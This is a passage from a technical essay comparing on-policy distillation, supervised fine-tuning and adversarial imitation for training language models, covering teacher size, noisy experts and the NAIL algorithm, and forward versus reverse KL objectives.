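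In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), however, the most accurate of several teachers was the least effective. A teacher's success could be predicted from whether it gave higher probability to tokens in the student's correct answers than to tokens in its wrong ones. This is close to testing whether α is large enough. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) reports how often a teacher's feedback to a 1.7B student had the wrong sign, raising the probability of tokens in wrong answers or lowering it for tokens in correct ones. The rate was 30.6% for a 4B teacher, 34.7% for a 30B teacher and 50.6% for a 235B teacher. Some of these cases are probably not errors, since a wrong answer can contain many sensible steps. This rise with teacher size is still what we would expect if large teachers' feedback reflects a standard that small students cannot meet.

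*Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same limit with Qwen2.5 models on school and competition mathematics. The 0.5B student peaked at 40.8% with a 3B teacher, 39.0% with a 7B teacher and 37.7% with a 14B teacher. Across the 25 student-teacher pairs, increasing the teacher's size helped only until the teacher was about as large as the student.

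### Noisy demonstrations

Sriraman and colleagues keep the student expressive enough and make the expert unreliable. At every token, the expert follows a clean policy π\* with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws from a noise distribution ν:

π_η = (1 − η) · π\* + η · ν

It then continues from whatever it has written, mistakes included. The student has to match the clean policy, which it never observes directly.

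Small error rates per token add up over a long demonstration. With 1% noise per token, 37% of 100-token demonstrations are free of noise. The share falls to 0.66% (0.99⁵⁰⁰) at 500 tokens and about one in 23,000 at 1,000 tokens.

In the worst case, only the clean demonstrations are useful. Sriraman and colleagues construct a task in which every wrong token leads to a dead end, and the two candidate policies differ only at the last step. With 500 tokens and 1% noise per token, about one demonstration in 150 reaches that step. For noise rate η and length H, the number of demonstrations needed by any learner restricted to stored ones grows exponentially, as (1 − η)^(−H), even if the learner knows the noise distribution exactly. An on-policy student writes the text itself, so it can avoid the dead ends, reach the last step and ask the expert there. The expert's reply is right at least 99% of the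 time.

Mistakes usually do less damage in ordinary text, since many are harmless and an expert can correct others. A developer with a verifier can also discard the spoiled demonstrations before SFT, though in this example that means generating about 150 for each one kept.

For on-policy learning, Sriraman and colleagues give an algorithm called NAIL, which needs a number of rounds of order

H² · log |Π| / ( ε² · (1 − η)² )

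to get within ε of the clean expert. This is polynomial in length, but a polynomial can be large. At 500 tokens, H² is 250,000, while the exponential factor for offline learning is only about 150. If we ignore constants and ε, the exponential overtakes H² at roughly 1,450 tokens. So the general guarantee is a statement about long answers, and it doesn't show that querying the expert is cheaper at every length.

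The result for deterministic experts is much stronger. If the clean expert always gives the same token in the same state, and the right token stays more likely than any single wrong one, another version of the algorithm needs a number of rounds that does not depend on length. This version does not require the noise level or distribution as input. Noise of 1%, spread over many tokens, raises the number of rounds by only about 2%.

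### Tests with noisy experts

The practical version of NAIL differs from ordinary on-policy distillation mainly in that the student writes its training answers by always taking the most likely token, instead of sampling each token from its probabilities. This keeps mistakes caused by random sampling out of the text that the expert judges.

Sriraman and colleagues first tried this on a synthetic task, in which a small transformer adds 31 numbers modulo 7 (keeping only the remainder after division by 7) and writes down each running total. They replaced 20% of the expert's tokens with random digits, and after the first wrong total, everything the expert wrote was random. Only 0.29% of demonstrations, about 8,800 out of 3 million, were entirely correct. SFT and ordinary distillation with forward or reverse KL learned nothing useful from the noisy demonstrations, while both versions of NAIL reached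 perfect accuracy.

With a clean expert, SFT learned fastest, as the older theory predicts. Ordinary distillation with forward KL stayed near chance even with a clean expert, because the simulated expert in this task gave random advice as soon as the student had made a mistake, and a student that samples its tokens makes many. A real teacher would usually give sensible advice after an error, so the experiment exaggerates the benefit of choosing the most likely token. In some runs with shorter sums, a little noise helped SFT, perhaps because it exposed the model to unusual states.

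The second test used GSM8K, with Gemma3-1B as the teacher and Gemma3-270M as the student. At a sampling temperature of 1, the teacher solved 59.9% of the problems. The student started at 9.1% and reached about 40% with either forward-KL method. Every on-policy method clearly beat SFT. To create noise, the researchers raised the teacher's temperature to 4, where it solved no problems and often wrote random characters. SFT and ordinary distillation then dropped to 0%, while NAIL still raised the student above its starting score.

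These results support the noise explanation less directly than they seem to. A high temperature flattens the teacher's probabilities but does not change their order, so a method that queries the teacher at sensible positions can still recover the best token. Nobody would train on text sampled at a temperature of 4 when they could lower the temperature. The cleaner comparison, at a temperature of 1, uses a student about a quarter of the teacher's size, which Sriraman and colleagues acknowledge probably cannot represent the teacher. On-policy training's advantage there fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation at least as well as it fits Sriraman and colleagues' own.

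Bad feedback can be systematic. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a student that learns from several teachers at once. Minimising forward KL leads the student to the ordinary average of the teachers' probabilities, while minimising reverse KL leads it to their geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose there are two teachers and a prompt has two possible answers. If one teacher is good and gives the correct answer 99% of the time, the student's probability of giving it depends on the other teacher.

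| Other teacher | Its probability for the correct answer | Student with forward KL | Student with reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.5 | 75% | 91% |
| Misleading | 0.001 | 50% | 24% |

When a student learns from several teachers with reverse KL, a teacher that spreads its probability evenly across answers has little effect, but one that is confidently wrong can prevent the student from learning the correct answer. Di and colleagues treat the student's starting model as one of the teachers, so the same applies to a single teacher combined with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They follow the usual practice of pairing forward KL with SFT and reverse KL with on-policy training. SDFT and one version of NAIL instead use forward KL on the student's own answers, which may be sensible if the teacher is sometimes confidently wrong.

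### Teachers and students with the same architecture

The two explanations conflict on whether on-policy distillation beats SFT even when the teacher is an RL-trained model with the student's own architecture. Sriraman and colleagues say it does, and use this claim to motivate their theory. A student's limits could not explain such an advantage. Zhang and colleagues tested this case on three tasks and found no advantage.

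The evidence favours Zhang and colleagues. One of the two works that Sriraman and colleagues cite, Thinking Machines Lab's experiment with an RL-trained copy of Qwen3-8B-Base, compared distillation with reinforcement learning rather than with SFT. Bao and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with training on the teacher's samples, and training on the samples scored less than one point lower when teacher and student shared a base model. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) suggests why such pairs are easy. The teacher's and student's probabilities for the student's tokens were closely correlated from the start and stayed so during training, whereas teachers from another model family differed from the student before training. Even in Sriraman and colleagues' own addition task, where expert and student were the same kind of small transformer, SFT was ahead as long as the expert was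 clean.

Part of the conflict comes from different standards of success. Zhang and colleagues ask whether the student matches the expert it learned from, while Sriraman and colleagues ask whether it matches a better expert hidden behind the noise. A student that copies a noisy expert perfectly meets only the first standard. No published experiment seems to have added a realistic amount of noise to an RL-trained copy of a language model and compared the methods. That would be the natural way to settle how much noise matters in practice.

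A student may also be unable to copy a teacher that shares its architecture. In SDFT, the teacher is nearly the same model as the student but has a demonstration in its prompt, and the student would have to produce the same output from the question alone. This may be why on-policy training worked better than using SFT to train the student on answers the teacher had written in advance.

The largest gap that Bao and colleagues report doesn't fit either explanation. In their most extreme pairing of a small teacher with a large student, training on the teacher's samples scored 28.4 points lower than on-policy distillation. A large model can presumably represent a small one from the same family, so SFT copies the small model's mistakes too. Their 0.5B teacher can have scored at most about 41%, but a 14B student distilled from it on-policy peaked at 77.7%. Much of that score must have come from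 the student's own ability, which distillation left mostly intact. With further training, the students of the smallest teachers tended to get worse while their agreement with the teacher kept improving. The advantage therefore depends on stopping before the imitation is complete, and a developer needs a measure of quality other than agreement with the teacher to know when to stop.

### What applies to adversarial imitation

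Adversarial imitation is on-policy, but it learns about the expert only from stored demonstrations. Sampling more of the student's answers adds no information about the expert, so the limits on learning from expert samples still apply.

| Obstacle | SFT | Adversarial imitation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert rarely gives an answer the student can learn | Applies | Applies | Replaced by the starting model's coverage |
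| Noise spoils most long demonstrations | Applies | Applies | Largely avoided |
| Per-token losses add up over long answers | Applies | Does not apply to a discriminator of whole answers | Applies to some forms |
| No efficient algorithm can nearly eliminate the growth with length | Applies | Applies | Does not apply if the learner reads the expert's probabilities |

In the three-answer problem, a discriminator whose only expert example is the elegant answer classifies both of the student's answers as non-expert, and its reward doesn't distinguish between them. When demonstrations are noisy, an ideal discriminator treats the expert's random mistakes as part of the expert's behaviour, so a policy that makes none of them is easier to distinguish from the expert.

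These are worst-case results, and they assume that only the demonstrations indicate which answers are good. A pretrained discriminator can also use what it learned in pretraining. RAL's judges could reject a product with the wrong last digit without having seen that multiplication before, and a similar judge could recognise a clumsy but correct proof. Zhang and colleagues cite related theory in which inverse reinforcement learning works even when the student is limited, assuming the true reward belongs to a known, finite set of candidates.

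Coverage also depends on what the discriminator receives. RARO's critic and RAL's judge are given the final answer but not the reasoning. If the expert solves a problem in three lines and the student needs 2,000 tokens of trial and error, their final answers can still be identical. The coverage coefficient might be 1,000 for complete solutions and close to 1 for final answers alone. This is probably one reason these methods can train students that could never reason the way the expert does. Leaving out the reasoning doesn't help with a poem or an essay, where the text itself is the answer.

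The on-policy guarantees need an expert that responds during training, but not always one that reveals its probabilities. Zhang and colleagues' analysis uses the teacher's probability for each complete answer, while NAIL requires only one sampled token from the expert at each position of the student's text. A commercial service that returns only text could supply these tokens if it lets the user write the beginning of the answer, but a 500-token answer would take 500 requests. GAD also learns from a text-only teacher, but it collects the teacher's answers once in advance, so it has the same limits as other methods that use stored demonstrations.
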